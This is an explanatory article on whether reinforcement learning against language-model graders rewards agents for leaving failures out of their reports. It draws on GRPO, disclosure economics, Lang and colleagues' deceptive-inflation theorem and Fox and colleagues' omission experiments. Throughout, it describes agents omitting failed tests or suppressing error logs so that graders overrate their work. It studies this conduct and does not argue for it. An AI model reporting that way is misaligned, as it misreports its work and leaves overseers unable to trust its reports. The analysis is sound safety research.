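# Whether training against language-model graders rewards leaving out unfavourable evidence

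## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, the outputs are scored, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For language models, the score increasingly comes from another language model, especially where no program can check the answer, as with a medical explanation or a report on finished work. Critics argue that this undermines honesty because a language-model grader checks what a text contains and overlooks what it leaves out. They conclude that a model trained on its scores will learn to present favourable evidence and omit the rest.

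Suppose an agent (a language model that runs programs and uses tools on its own) has to repair some software and report on the result. It runs five tests, of which three pass and two fail. Its report accurately describes the three passes, with the output of each, and leaves out the two failures. Every sentence in the report is true, but most readers will conclude that the repair works. The argument predicts that training on a grader's scores makes such reports more common, but whether it does depends on how a score changes a model.

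### How a policy learns from a grader

The policy is the model being trained, and the grader is the model whose score serves as the reward. The grader is also called a judge, a verifier or a reward model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, divide graders into two types. Discriminative graders produce a score directly from a prompt and an answer, while generative graders first write a critique and then derive the score from it. Both types can score a whole answer or each step separately.

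Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a typical version of the loop for questions in medicine and science. For each prompt the policy writes 16 answers, which differ because the model samples its words at random. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads each answer beside a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. In one variant it decides criterion by criterion whether the answer qualifies, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer has earned:

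r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. An essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If there is one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets the essential and important ones but misses the optional one would get 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85.

The last step is the update. Gunjal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares the outputs for one prompt with each other. Each output gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

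A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes each word of an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The absolute level of the scores doesn't matter, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every output gets the same score, whether that score is 0.9 or 0.1. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on update rules of this kind, lists the diversity of rewards within the group among the factors that determine how informative the comparison is.

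The score is a stand-in for true quality, which the developer hoped to measure. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to an observation Charles Goodhart made in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, where pushing the measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. If the argument about missing evidence is right, the strong form will occur, and scores will rise while readers learn less from the reports.

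### Omission and commission

The agent's report contains no false statement. Its fault is an omission, meaning relevant information that the policy had but its output lacks. If the report had claimed that all five tests succeeded, the fault would have been a commission, meaning false or altered content in the output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for medical notes, where an omission removes a fact from the note and a commission adds or alters one.

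An omission, in the sense used here, leaves out evidence that the agent had and that would change what a reader concludes. An agent that never ran the two failing tests may have done its job badly, but it hasn't omitted their results. Leaving things out is often right. Fox and colleagues point out that a concise note can legitimately drop facts from the consultation, so a grader that deducted marks for every absent detail would be a poor grader too.

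OpenAI (2025) uses a similar pair of terms in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. "Lying by commission" means making intentionally untrue statements, and "lying by omission" means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Both are violations by default, but the document ranks omission as less serious. The argument about training does not require the omission to be deliberate. A policy could acquire the habit through training updates alone, without anything that could properly be called an intention to mislead. It would then write selectively complete outputs, which look complete to the grader because they include all the favourable evidence.

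### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The grader does not notice what is missing from an output.
2. The grader lowers the score when an output states unfavourable facts.
3. The policy sometimes produces the selective version already, so training can reinforce it.
4. The habit carries over to new prompts.

The group comparison shows why a grader that cannot detect omissions neither rewards nor punishes them. Premise 1 alone therefore does not establish that such a grader encourages omissions.

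Suppose there are eight reports on the five tests, equally good except that six mention all five results and two mention only the successes. (The scores here are invented.) A grader that neither detects omissions nor penalises reported failures gives all eight 0.8. Every advantage is then zero, so the update doesn't make selective reports more or less common. If the same grader takes off 0.2 whenever a report states a failure, the full reports get 0.6 and the selective ones still get 0.8. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation about 0.087, which gives each selective report an advantage of about +1.73 and each full report about −0.58. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to leave out failures. Since the grader misses omissions in both cases, this preference comes entirely from premise 2.

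Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, a deduction of 0.02 would have produced the same advantages as the deduction of 0.2, since the gap and the spread shrink together. In real groups, reports also differ in clarity and correctness. Those differences widen the spread, so a deduction of 0.02 would usually have little effect on the advantages in any one group. But a small deduction that is always in the same direction can still add up over thousands of groups.

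Premise 2 can also fail in the opposite direction. A grader might give credit for the two failures because the fuller report contains more that earns points. This is more likely when a rubric consists of presence-based criteria, which an output satisfies by containing something. The full reports would then score above the selective ones, and training would favour candour even though the grader never noticed that the selective reports left anything out. So premise 1 does not determine whether training favours omission or candour.

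### Why a grader might miss an omission

Premise 1 covers three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

In one case, the grader sees only the report, so it cannot discover the two failures, however skilled it is. At most, if the report describes three tests and gives no total, the grader might suspect that there were others. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation for human evaluators. In its example, an agent installs software and can redirect error messages away from the log. The evaluator sees only the log, and a clean log may mean either that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid the error. The obvious remedy is to give the grader the full record, but for a long task, having the grader read it all may cost too much.

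A grader may also miss an omission even when it has the source. Here the output of all five tests is in the grader's prompt, next to the report. Checking a statement in the report is fairly easy, because the grader only has to look for its support in the record. To find an omission, it must go through the record, decide which entries matter, and look for each of them in the report. Fox and colleagues suggest that the open-ended question "Is anything missing?" gives the grader nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point to.

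Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) propose in *AbsenceBench* that language models have trouble noticing deleted text because of how they are designed. Current models are mostly transformers, which process text through a mechanism called attention. At each step, the model compares a query with a set of keys, which belong to the pieces of text in its input. A deleted line has no key in the edited text, so the model has nothing to attend to at that spot. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it cannot be complete. When the grader also has the source, the missing line has keys there, and the edited text lacks only a mark where the line used to be. A grader might therefore avoid the difficulty by starting from the source and looking up each fact in turn.

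Finally, a grader that could find the gap may still give full marks because its instructions do not require it to look. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from grader error. They call it verifier failure when the grader credits a criterion that stronger graders reject, and a rubric-design limitation when even strong graders applying the rubric favour answers that are worse overall. A rubric might require the agent's report to describe the tests, quote their output and explain the repair, and the selective report would meet all three criteria. Better criteria would help to some extent. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, for example, include "pitfall" items, which an answer satisfies by avoiding a common error such as misinformation. But someone writing a rubric before the agent starts work cannot name the two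 tests that will fail. The rubric can only require in general terms that the report account for every test, and a grader that has no record of the tests, or that misses the gap when reading the record, will judge this wrongly.

### Where the preference could come from

Premise 2 can hold even if the grader has no bias against candour. A grader that has to rate the repair will rightly score one with two failed tests below one with none. If it relies on the report for the test results, it will score the full version as a repair that passed three tests out of five and the selective version as a repair that passed every test mentioned, so a sensible rule for judging repairs ends up penalising the reporting of failures.

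This makes premise 2 more plausible for some tasks than for others. If the score is supposed to cover the quality of the work, stated failures will lower it. If the grader has to rate only the reporting, a plain account of two failures need not lower the score and may raise it for thoroughness. Much also depends on how the grader treats missing information. A suspicious grader would mark down a report that gives no total, whereas a trusting one would show selection neglect, the human tendency to judge the evidence presented without asking how someone chose it. Formal models of disclosure also describe this tendency.

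### What the policy must already do, and what it must carry over

Reinforcement works only on outputs the policy produces. If every sampled report lists all five results, the grader never scores a selective one, so how it would score one has no effect. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines exposure as the rate at which the policy produces a flawed pattern multiplied by the rate at which the grader accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of outputs in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded instances. For example, if a step has 1,000 outputs, one in 50 is a selective report, and the grader accepts 90% of those, the policy would receive 18 rewards per step for leaving out the failures. The formula is for graders that accept or reject. For graders that score on a scale, the closest equivalent of acceptance is a score above the group's average.

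If a grader can't detect omissions, it will accept selective reports about as often as complete ones, so most of the variation in exposure will come from the policy. When selective reports are rare, the process is slower, but the reward for each one is no weaker. In the invented example, a lone selective report among eight would get an advantage of about 2.65, against 1.73 if there were two. The advantage of each shrinks as selective reports become more common, and reaches zero when all eight are selective. By then the policy has stopped producing complete reports for that prompt, and comparing the eight can no longer bring them back.

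So far, the argument covers only prompts that the policy sees in training. For it to matter in use, the policy must also leave out failures on tasks it has never seen, with no grader present. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) suggests a way to predict which lessons carry over to new tasks. It studies models that learn to answer factual questions or to abstain. In these models, lessons from a grader's verdicts on single answers tend to stay with those questions, while lessons from its verdicts on a kind of question, or on the form of an answer, carry over to new ones. On a new question, the policy can rely only on features of the question and the form of its own answer.

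By that standard, selective reporting is a good candidate to carry over to new tasks. The rule "list what succeeded" applies to any test report, unlike "do not mention the date-parsing test", which is useful in only one project, and the record of a new task usually shows which results were successes. Extending results on short factual answers to reports on an agent's work is still an inference. A policy could also learn a narrower rule, such as dropping failures only from reports in the layout it was trained on.

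## When does hiding bad news raise the expected score?

Leaving out a bad result raises the expected score only if the grader scores a response that omits the result higher than one that reports it. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, with sellers in place of the model being trained and buyers in place of the grader. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, a seller who cannot lie will reveal everything, including the bad news, which goes against the argument that training rewards omission.

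### Why silence can force full disclosure

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may write a vague label or leave it blank, but anything written on it must be true, because buyers can check it after the sale at no cost. Suppose the seller labels a box "at least six apples". If there were seven in the box, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that there are exactly six. By the same reasoning, they take a blank label to mean that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best to print the exact number.

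Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a seller who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The seller can always report everything, so the report the seller chooses must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the seller's strategy does not overestimate on average, so the estimates after the chosen reports have the same mean as the estimates after full disclosure. Since none of them is lower and the means are equal, none can be higher, and the seller gains nothing by concealing data.

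Milgrom points out that this relies on a strong assumption, which is in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In the five-test example, the grader would need the number of results but not the results themselves, because a report of only three passes would imply that the other two tests failed.

Readers must also know which conclusion the hidden facts support. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, describe a centrist incumbent who learns whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit voters better. Revealing either fact would lose the incumbent the election. In the outcome that passes their plausibility test, the incumbent therefore stays silent in both cases, and voters learn nothing from the silence. Omissions from test reports are easier to interpret, since an agent that wants a high score would rather report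 a pass than a failure.

A seller can still report selectively to a sceptical buyer when there is a limit on length. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only k observations when the seller has more than k. In equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer corrects for this by assuming that each unreported observation is no better than the worst reported one. A buyer who does not make that correction will overrate the product.

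### Senders with no evidence and readers with no suspicion

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. In Dye's model, the sender has either one piece of evidence or none, so a sender with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no evidence. Readers lower their estimate when a sender is silent, but not as far as they would if they saw the bad news, because some silent senders have nothing to report. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, note that disclosure in this model becomes less selective as the sender becomes more likely to have evidence.

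Their own model gives the opposite result. Each person in a long chain observes one signal, may inherit others, and chooses which to pass on. As messages become almost certain to arrive, people conceal everything except the most favourable kind of signal. The results differ because Dye's sender has at most one piece of evidence, so disclosing it proves that nothing else is hidden. In the chain, each good signal also suggests that somebody left out a run of bad ones, so only the strongest signals are worth passing on. An agent's test record is closer to the chain in this respect, since one reported pass doesn't rule out unreported failures.

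In all of these models, readers ask what is missing. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people do. Participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of six numbers, each drawn by a computer from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if that side had fewer than three. Before starting, participants had to answer control questions about this rule correctly.

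Suppose someone sees 130, guesses "above", and is then shown 110, 130 and 150 (these draws are invented). The four visible numbers average 130. But the two missing ones must be below 100, so each is 70 in expectation, and the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. Enke compared people in this position with a control group that had the same information but saw a 70 or a 130 on the screen in place of each missing number. The first group's estimates leaned significantly towards the numbers they had seen.

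Few people partially corrected for the missing numbers. For 60% of participants, the typical response matched either the correct calculation or the plain average of the visible numbers. Among those who followed a stable rule, 87% fit one of these two patterns. Reminding participants about the missing numbers cut neglect of them by about half, while harder arithmetic increased it even when the missing numbers were no harder to infer. Enke concludes that many participants never thought of the missing numbers.

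Senders can exploit receivers who are not sceptical enough about silence. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong selection neglect, the failure to account for how evidence was selected, in an investment game where people learned from other people's outcomes.

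A grader with fixed weights gets no feedback during training about what an output left out. These experiments tested people, though, and researchers have measured separately how well language-model graders notice omissions.

### A worked example

How much a policy can gain by hiding bad news depends on how the grader scores an omission. Suppose a fact about the policy's work is good with probability 0.5, and the policy has evidence about it with probability 0.8, whether the fact is good or bad. The policy can state the fact or leave it out, but it cannot lie. The score is the probability the grader assigns to "good", so a stated good fact scores 1 and a stated bad fact scores 0.

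A policy that discloses everything will state a good fact 40% of the time, state a bad fact 40% of the time, and stay silent the remaining 20%. A policy that hides bad facts will state a good fact 40% of the time and stay silent the other 60%. If s is the score for silence, the average scores are:

Full disclosure: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × s = 0.4 + 0.2s

Hiding bad facts: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × s = 0.4 + 0.6s

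A naive grader learns nothing from silence and leaves its estimate at 0.5. Full disclosure then averages 0.5 and hiding averages 0.7.

Now suppose the grader is told which policy it is scoring. A policy that hides bad facts is silent when the fact is good but it has no evidence (probability 0.1) and whenever the fact is bad (probability 0.5). The grader therefore scores silence at 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, and the average score falls to 0.5. Under full disclosure, the policy is silent only when it has no evidence, so the grader scores silence at 0.5. The average is again 0.5, so hiding no longer raises it.

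### Why a well-informed grader can still reward hiding

That equality compares two policies, each scored by a grader that has adjusted to it. In training, however, the same grader scores several outputs for the same prompt. When the policy has unfavourable evidence, an output that reports it scores 0 and one that omits it scores 0.17, so the update makes omission more likely. If the outputs are otherwise alike, GRPO's scaling gives this gap of 0.17 the same effect on the update as the naive grader's gap of 0.5.

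The table gives the average scores when the grader's treatment of silence stays fixed.

| Score for silence | Hiding bad facts | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (naive) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.17 (expects hiding) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0 (treats silence as proof of bad news) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Hiding raises the expected score by 0.4s, so it is rewarded under any fixed grader that scores silence above zero. Premise 1, that the grader does not notice omissions, therefore matters less. A grader can account for exactly how often the policy omits bad facts, lower the score for silence by the right amount, and still score each omission above an admission. Updating the grader as the policy changes lowers the score for silence from 0.5 to 0.17, but hiding has the advantage at both values. The lower score also applies to the policy's honest silences, when it really has no evidence.

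Telling the grader when the policy has evidence would remove the advantage, because silence in those cases would then score 0, as in the models of Grossman and Milgrom. Making evidence more common shrinks the advantage. If the policy had evidence 95% of the time, a grader that accounted for hiding would score silence at about 0.05.

Another way to encourage disclosure is to give credit for the admission itself. Stating a bad fact would score higher than leaving it out if the bonus were more than 0.17 under the grader that expects hiding, or more than 0.5 under the naive grader. Graders that reward extra content may give some of this credit even if nobody intended them to.

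### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Lang and colleagues developed a general theory of this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and a reward model learns from their choices. In their model, an agent's work is a sequence of states, s, with a true return G(s), the total reward for what really happened. The evaluator sees only some observations of it, such as a log, and has beliefs about which sequences could have produced them. The observed return is the true return averaged over those sequences, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs:

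G_obs(s) = the evaluator's expected value of G, given the observations that s produces

G measures how good the work is, and G_obs measures how good it looks. A policy's true performance, J, is the average of G over everything it does, and its apparent performance, J_obs, is the same average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given state always produces the same observation, standard training with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest J_obs.

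The evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error of a sequence is G_obs − G when the work looks better than it is, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when it looks worse than it is, and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use the policy averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
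- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

Overjustification gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but the work suffers. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going over last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Hiding bad facts from the naive grader in the worked example counts as deceptive inflation because it raises both the grader's average overestimation error and the policy's apparent performance. If a good fact is worth 1 and a bad fact 0, the grader overestimates by 0.5 each time a bad fact goes unmentioned. This happens in 50% of cases under the hiding policy and 10% under full disclosure, so the average overestimation error is 0.25 rather than 0.05. Apparent performance is 0.7 under the hiding policy and 0.5 under full disclosure.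 The definition of deceptive inflation does not require a false statement or an intention to deceive.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues compares the policy that training selects, which has the highest J_obs, with the policy that has the highest J. If neither policy is best on both measures, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the policy with the highest J.

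The proof starts from the fact that, for any sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives:

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. If it has more overestimation, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If it has less underestimation, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

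A grader that knows the policy gives both policies 0.5, and Lang and colleagues also prove a general form of this result. If the evaluator knows the policy and the environment exactly and reasons perfectly about them, J_obs equals J for every policy. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. In their main model, the evaluator's beliefs do not change with the policy, so a policy can gain by moving away from what the evaluator expects.

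### How much suspicion is enough?

The paper's software-installation example shows how suspicious the evaluator has to be. An agent has installed graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r points.

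If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1. Or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −4 − r. An evaluator who gives the hidden failure a probability of p will value the log at 1 − p(5 + r). A failure that appears in the log has a total of −4. Hiding therefore looks better than logging the failure if:

p < 5 / (5 + r)

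With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so training favours open logging only if the evaluator, on seeing a quiet log, thinks it more than 83% likely that the agent hid a failure. With r = 5 the threshold is 50%. With r = 0, nothing short of certainty is enough. The same is true in the worked example, because a hidden bad fact there counts no more heavily than an admitted one.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1, and the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure. With open logging, true and apparent performance are both 3.5. Suppressing errors lowers true performance to 3 but raises apparent performance to 4.5, so training selects suppression.

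More suspicion would correct this case but lead training to the wrong action in others. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely will value the resulting quiet log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with open logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator will value it accurately. Training then selects an attempt that will probably fail, because its log shows that the agent hid nothing. In this example, if the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads training to the right action. Training selects suppression when suspicion is below the threshold and the open attempt when it is above.

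In a second example, the evaluator's suspicion leads directly to over-reporting. The agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Ordinary logging records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. Verbose logging also records success, but in a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose the installation works half the time and the long log takes 1 point off. If the evaluator thinks a quiet log is less than 30% likely to mean success, training selects verbose logging, which loses half a point on average. If the evaluator is more trusting than that, training selects skipping NumPy, because a quiet log then earns credit without the risk of a visible error. Training never selects the best choice, which is to install NumPy with ordinary logging, however much the evaluator trusts a quiet log.

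Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds in simulations by training a reward model on a synthetic evaluator's choices and computing the best policy for it. In the CUDA example, behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four of the settings they tested. This confirms the algebra, but the simulations did not involve a language model.

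They also tried giving the learning system a correct model of what the evaluator sees and believes. In three of four test cases this produced the best policy where standard training had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. It did not do so in the fourth, the CUDA example with moderate suspicion. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learning system cannot infer from the evaluator's choices how much each of those two outcomes is worth. In another case they construct, two of three actions look identical to the evaluator, and no way of answering the comparisons would lead training to the best action.

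### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine which of the two failures will occur, and they can affect reports in opposite ways. Deceptive inflation can lead a report to leave out what went wrong, while overjustification can lead it to include too much detail. In the examples, the outcome depends on how the evaluator interprets a quiet log. The evaluator's limited view of the work is therefore not enough to establish that training favours omission.

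The theorem also applies only when apparent and true performance have different best policies. In the worked example, hiding a bad fact does not change the fact, so hiding it and disclosing it give the same true performance, J. The theorem therefore does not apply, even though hiding meets the definition of deceptive inflation. If true quality included how candid the report is, hiding would lower J and the theorem could apply. The theorem also describes the best policy under unlimited data. A real training run can reinforce only what the policy already produces, so it may not reach that best policy.

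Real graders may also not resemble the modelled evaluator, who calculates an expected return for each set of observations and prefers the higher one with a probability that depends on the difference between them. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for people, who in complex settings form beliefs about only a few features of the work, rather than everything that might have happened.

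A language-model grader may treat omissions inconsistently. If its rubric requires an item, the grader gives no credit when that item is missing, as a sceptical reader would, but if no criterion covers the item, the grader ignores the gap. The same grader could act like Grossman's buyer on one fact and like Enke's neglectful participants on the next. To find out whether hiding a particular failure raises the score, one would have to compare the grader's scores for two versions of the same report, one that states the failure and one that leaves it out.

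## Do language-model graders notice what is missing?

Fox and colleagues made this kind of comparison with clinical notes. They gave language-model graders the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, and compared the scores for a complete note and a copy that lacked one fact. A careful reader could have found the omission by checking the note against the transcript. Most graders scored the two notes almost the same, although they reliably gave lower scores to notes with false or altered content.

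### Removing one fact from a note

The test needs an original note that includes everything important. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, and every one differed materially from its transcript. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, had other models check the list, and repaired the note to match it. To test the listing step, they ran it on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists.

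Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the recorded facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. The evaluation set has 293 omissions. In 150, the fact is completely gone; in 86, a fragment remains; and in 57, the full fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The set also has 202 commissions for comparison, in which the copy contains an added or altered statement.

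The main measure is paired discrimination, which is how often a grader scores the flawed note below its intact version, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.5.

### Eight graders

The eight grader designs combine three choices. The grader checks either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or completeness as well. It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers either once or eight times, and the eight answers are combined using some form of average. All eight designs use the same GPT-family model, which has to answer without reasoning first.

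| What the grader checks | Answer | Times asked | Commissions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
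| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Low scores on omissions are unsurprising when a grader is told to check only faithfulness, but adding completeness to the instructions raised them by only 0.04 to 0.08.

The design with the best result on omissions did somewhat better when the missing fact mattered more. It scored 0.683 on critical facts, 0.586 on supporting ones and 0.568 on peripheral ones. How much of the fact remained in the note made a larger difference. The design scored 0.690 when the fact was gone completely, 0.607 when a fragment survived, and 0.526 when the note restated the fact elsewhere, usually under a different heading. If the result carries over, many graders would hardly mark down an agent's report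 that left failed tests out of its summary and mentioned them only in an appendix.

The errors of commission came from an earlier round of construction, which might have made them easier to catch. The same design still scored 0.827 on a separate set of texts with errors that physicians had labelled. Fox and colleagues had no similar outside check for the omissions.

They repeated part of the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. When asked once for a score covering both faithfulness and completeness, it reached 0.961 on commissions and 0.683 on omissions. It was also better than the GPT-family grader at judging notes one at a time. Gemini flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the complete ones. With the same prompt, the GPT-family grader flagged 4.7% and 5.7%, so it could not tell them apart. Gemini always reasons a little before answering, which may account for some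 of its advantage.

### What the gap would mean in training

A hospital checking a single note has no complete version to compare it with, so paired discrimination overstates how well a grader could notice omissions there. In training, GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt, which resemble the pairs in this experiment when some include a fact that others leave out. However, Fox and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these graders, so applying their figures to training is an inference.

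Take a group of two notes that differ in one fact. After GRPO's scaling, the note with the higher score has an advantage of +1 and the other has −1, while a tie gives both zero. The complete note's average advantage is therefore the probability that it scores higher minus the probability that it scores lower. If d is the paired discrimination, this comes to:

average advantage = 2d − 1

For the best design in the table, the intact note's average advantage would be 0.27 over a note with an omission and 0.88 over a note with a false statement. For the simplest design, in the first row, these would be 0 and 0.75. Training on these graders would therefore discourage false statements much more strongly than omissions.

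Training against these graders would still discourage omissions a little, since none of the eight designs scored below 0.5. Even a grader with far too many false alarms for a hospital could have this effect. For example, the yes/no completeness check, repeated eight times, flagged 42% of notes with an omission and 32% of complete notes. For training to reward omission, a preference against unfavourable facts (premise 2) would have to outweigh this effect, though with the simplest design any such preference would be enough.

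The experiment cannot show whether graders have that preference, because most of the deletions were neutral. Fox and colleagues removed allergies and examination findings to create a gap of known size, and leaving these out does not usually make a note look better. A fixed set of notes also can't show the effect of training, where a policy would keep changing what it leaves out and might settle on the omissions its grader is worst at catching.

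### Rewording the question

If graders miss omissions because they aren't asked about them clearly enough, better prompts should help. Fox and colleagues tested this on a grader they use commercially, whose prompt includes the statement that omissions are not errors. Deleting the statement changed paired discrimination on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 0.556. That instruction also increased the share of flawed notes that the grader flagged from 13% to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%.

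Asking the grader eight times instead of once added 0.036 on average across the designs. GEPA is an optimiser that runs a prompt on examples and rewrites it using an account of its mistakes. Its rewrite of the best single-prompt grader gained only 0.004 on consultations not used in the optimisation.

An earlier run of the optimiser had produced a prompt that told the grader to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the grader had to answer at once and could not work through these steps. When Fox and colleagues let it reason at length, the prompt's score on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669. Reasoning helped an ordinary prompt about as much, raising its score from 0.570 to 0.670, but barely changed the score of a handwritten prompt with eight worked examples. Reasoning also improved the detection of commissions, so the gap in detection between the two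 kinds of error did not close.

### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues then built the listing procedure into the grader. One model call lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance. A third checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The grader therefore answers about 38 closed questions about whether a particular fact is present, rather than one open question about whether anything is missing.

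The table compares this pipeline with the optimiser's prompt when the grader is allowed to reason, and with a simpler method that lists facts but does not audit the list. The last two columns show how often each grader flagged a single note.

| Grader | Paired, omissions | Paired, commissions | Flagged, with omission | Flagged, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
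| Optimiser's prompt with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Simple list, no audit | 0.817 | 0.665 | 99.0% | 98.7% |

The repair is partial, since even the optimiser's prompt missed almost two thirds of the flawed notes. It detected only 4 of the 57 flawed notes in which the fact still appeared elsewhere, and the pipeline detected none of them.

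The two list-based graders at the bottom of the table are the clearest contrary result, because they detect omissions better than commissions. Whether a grader overlooks omissions evidently depends on its method. A grader that only checks for expected facts is weak at detecting invented statements, since adding one doesn't remove any of those facts.

The list accounted for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary grader the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.786 on the same notes.

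How the system combines those verdicts also matters. If it averages them, one missing fact among 38 barely changes the score. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging every note with an absent critical fact caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. The rubric reward of Gunjal and colleagues is also a weighted average, so a single omission would have little effect on it unless the missing fact had a large weight or the outputs were otherwise very similar.

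Cost is an obstacle to using such a grader in training. The full pipeline cost $0.45 a note, about ten times as much as the optimiser's prompt. The cost fell to $0.14 a note when several notes on the same consultation shared one list. GRPO would allow a similar saving, because all the outputs for a prompt can have the same source.

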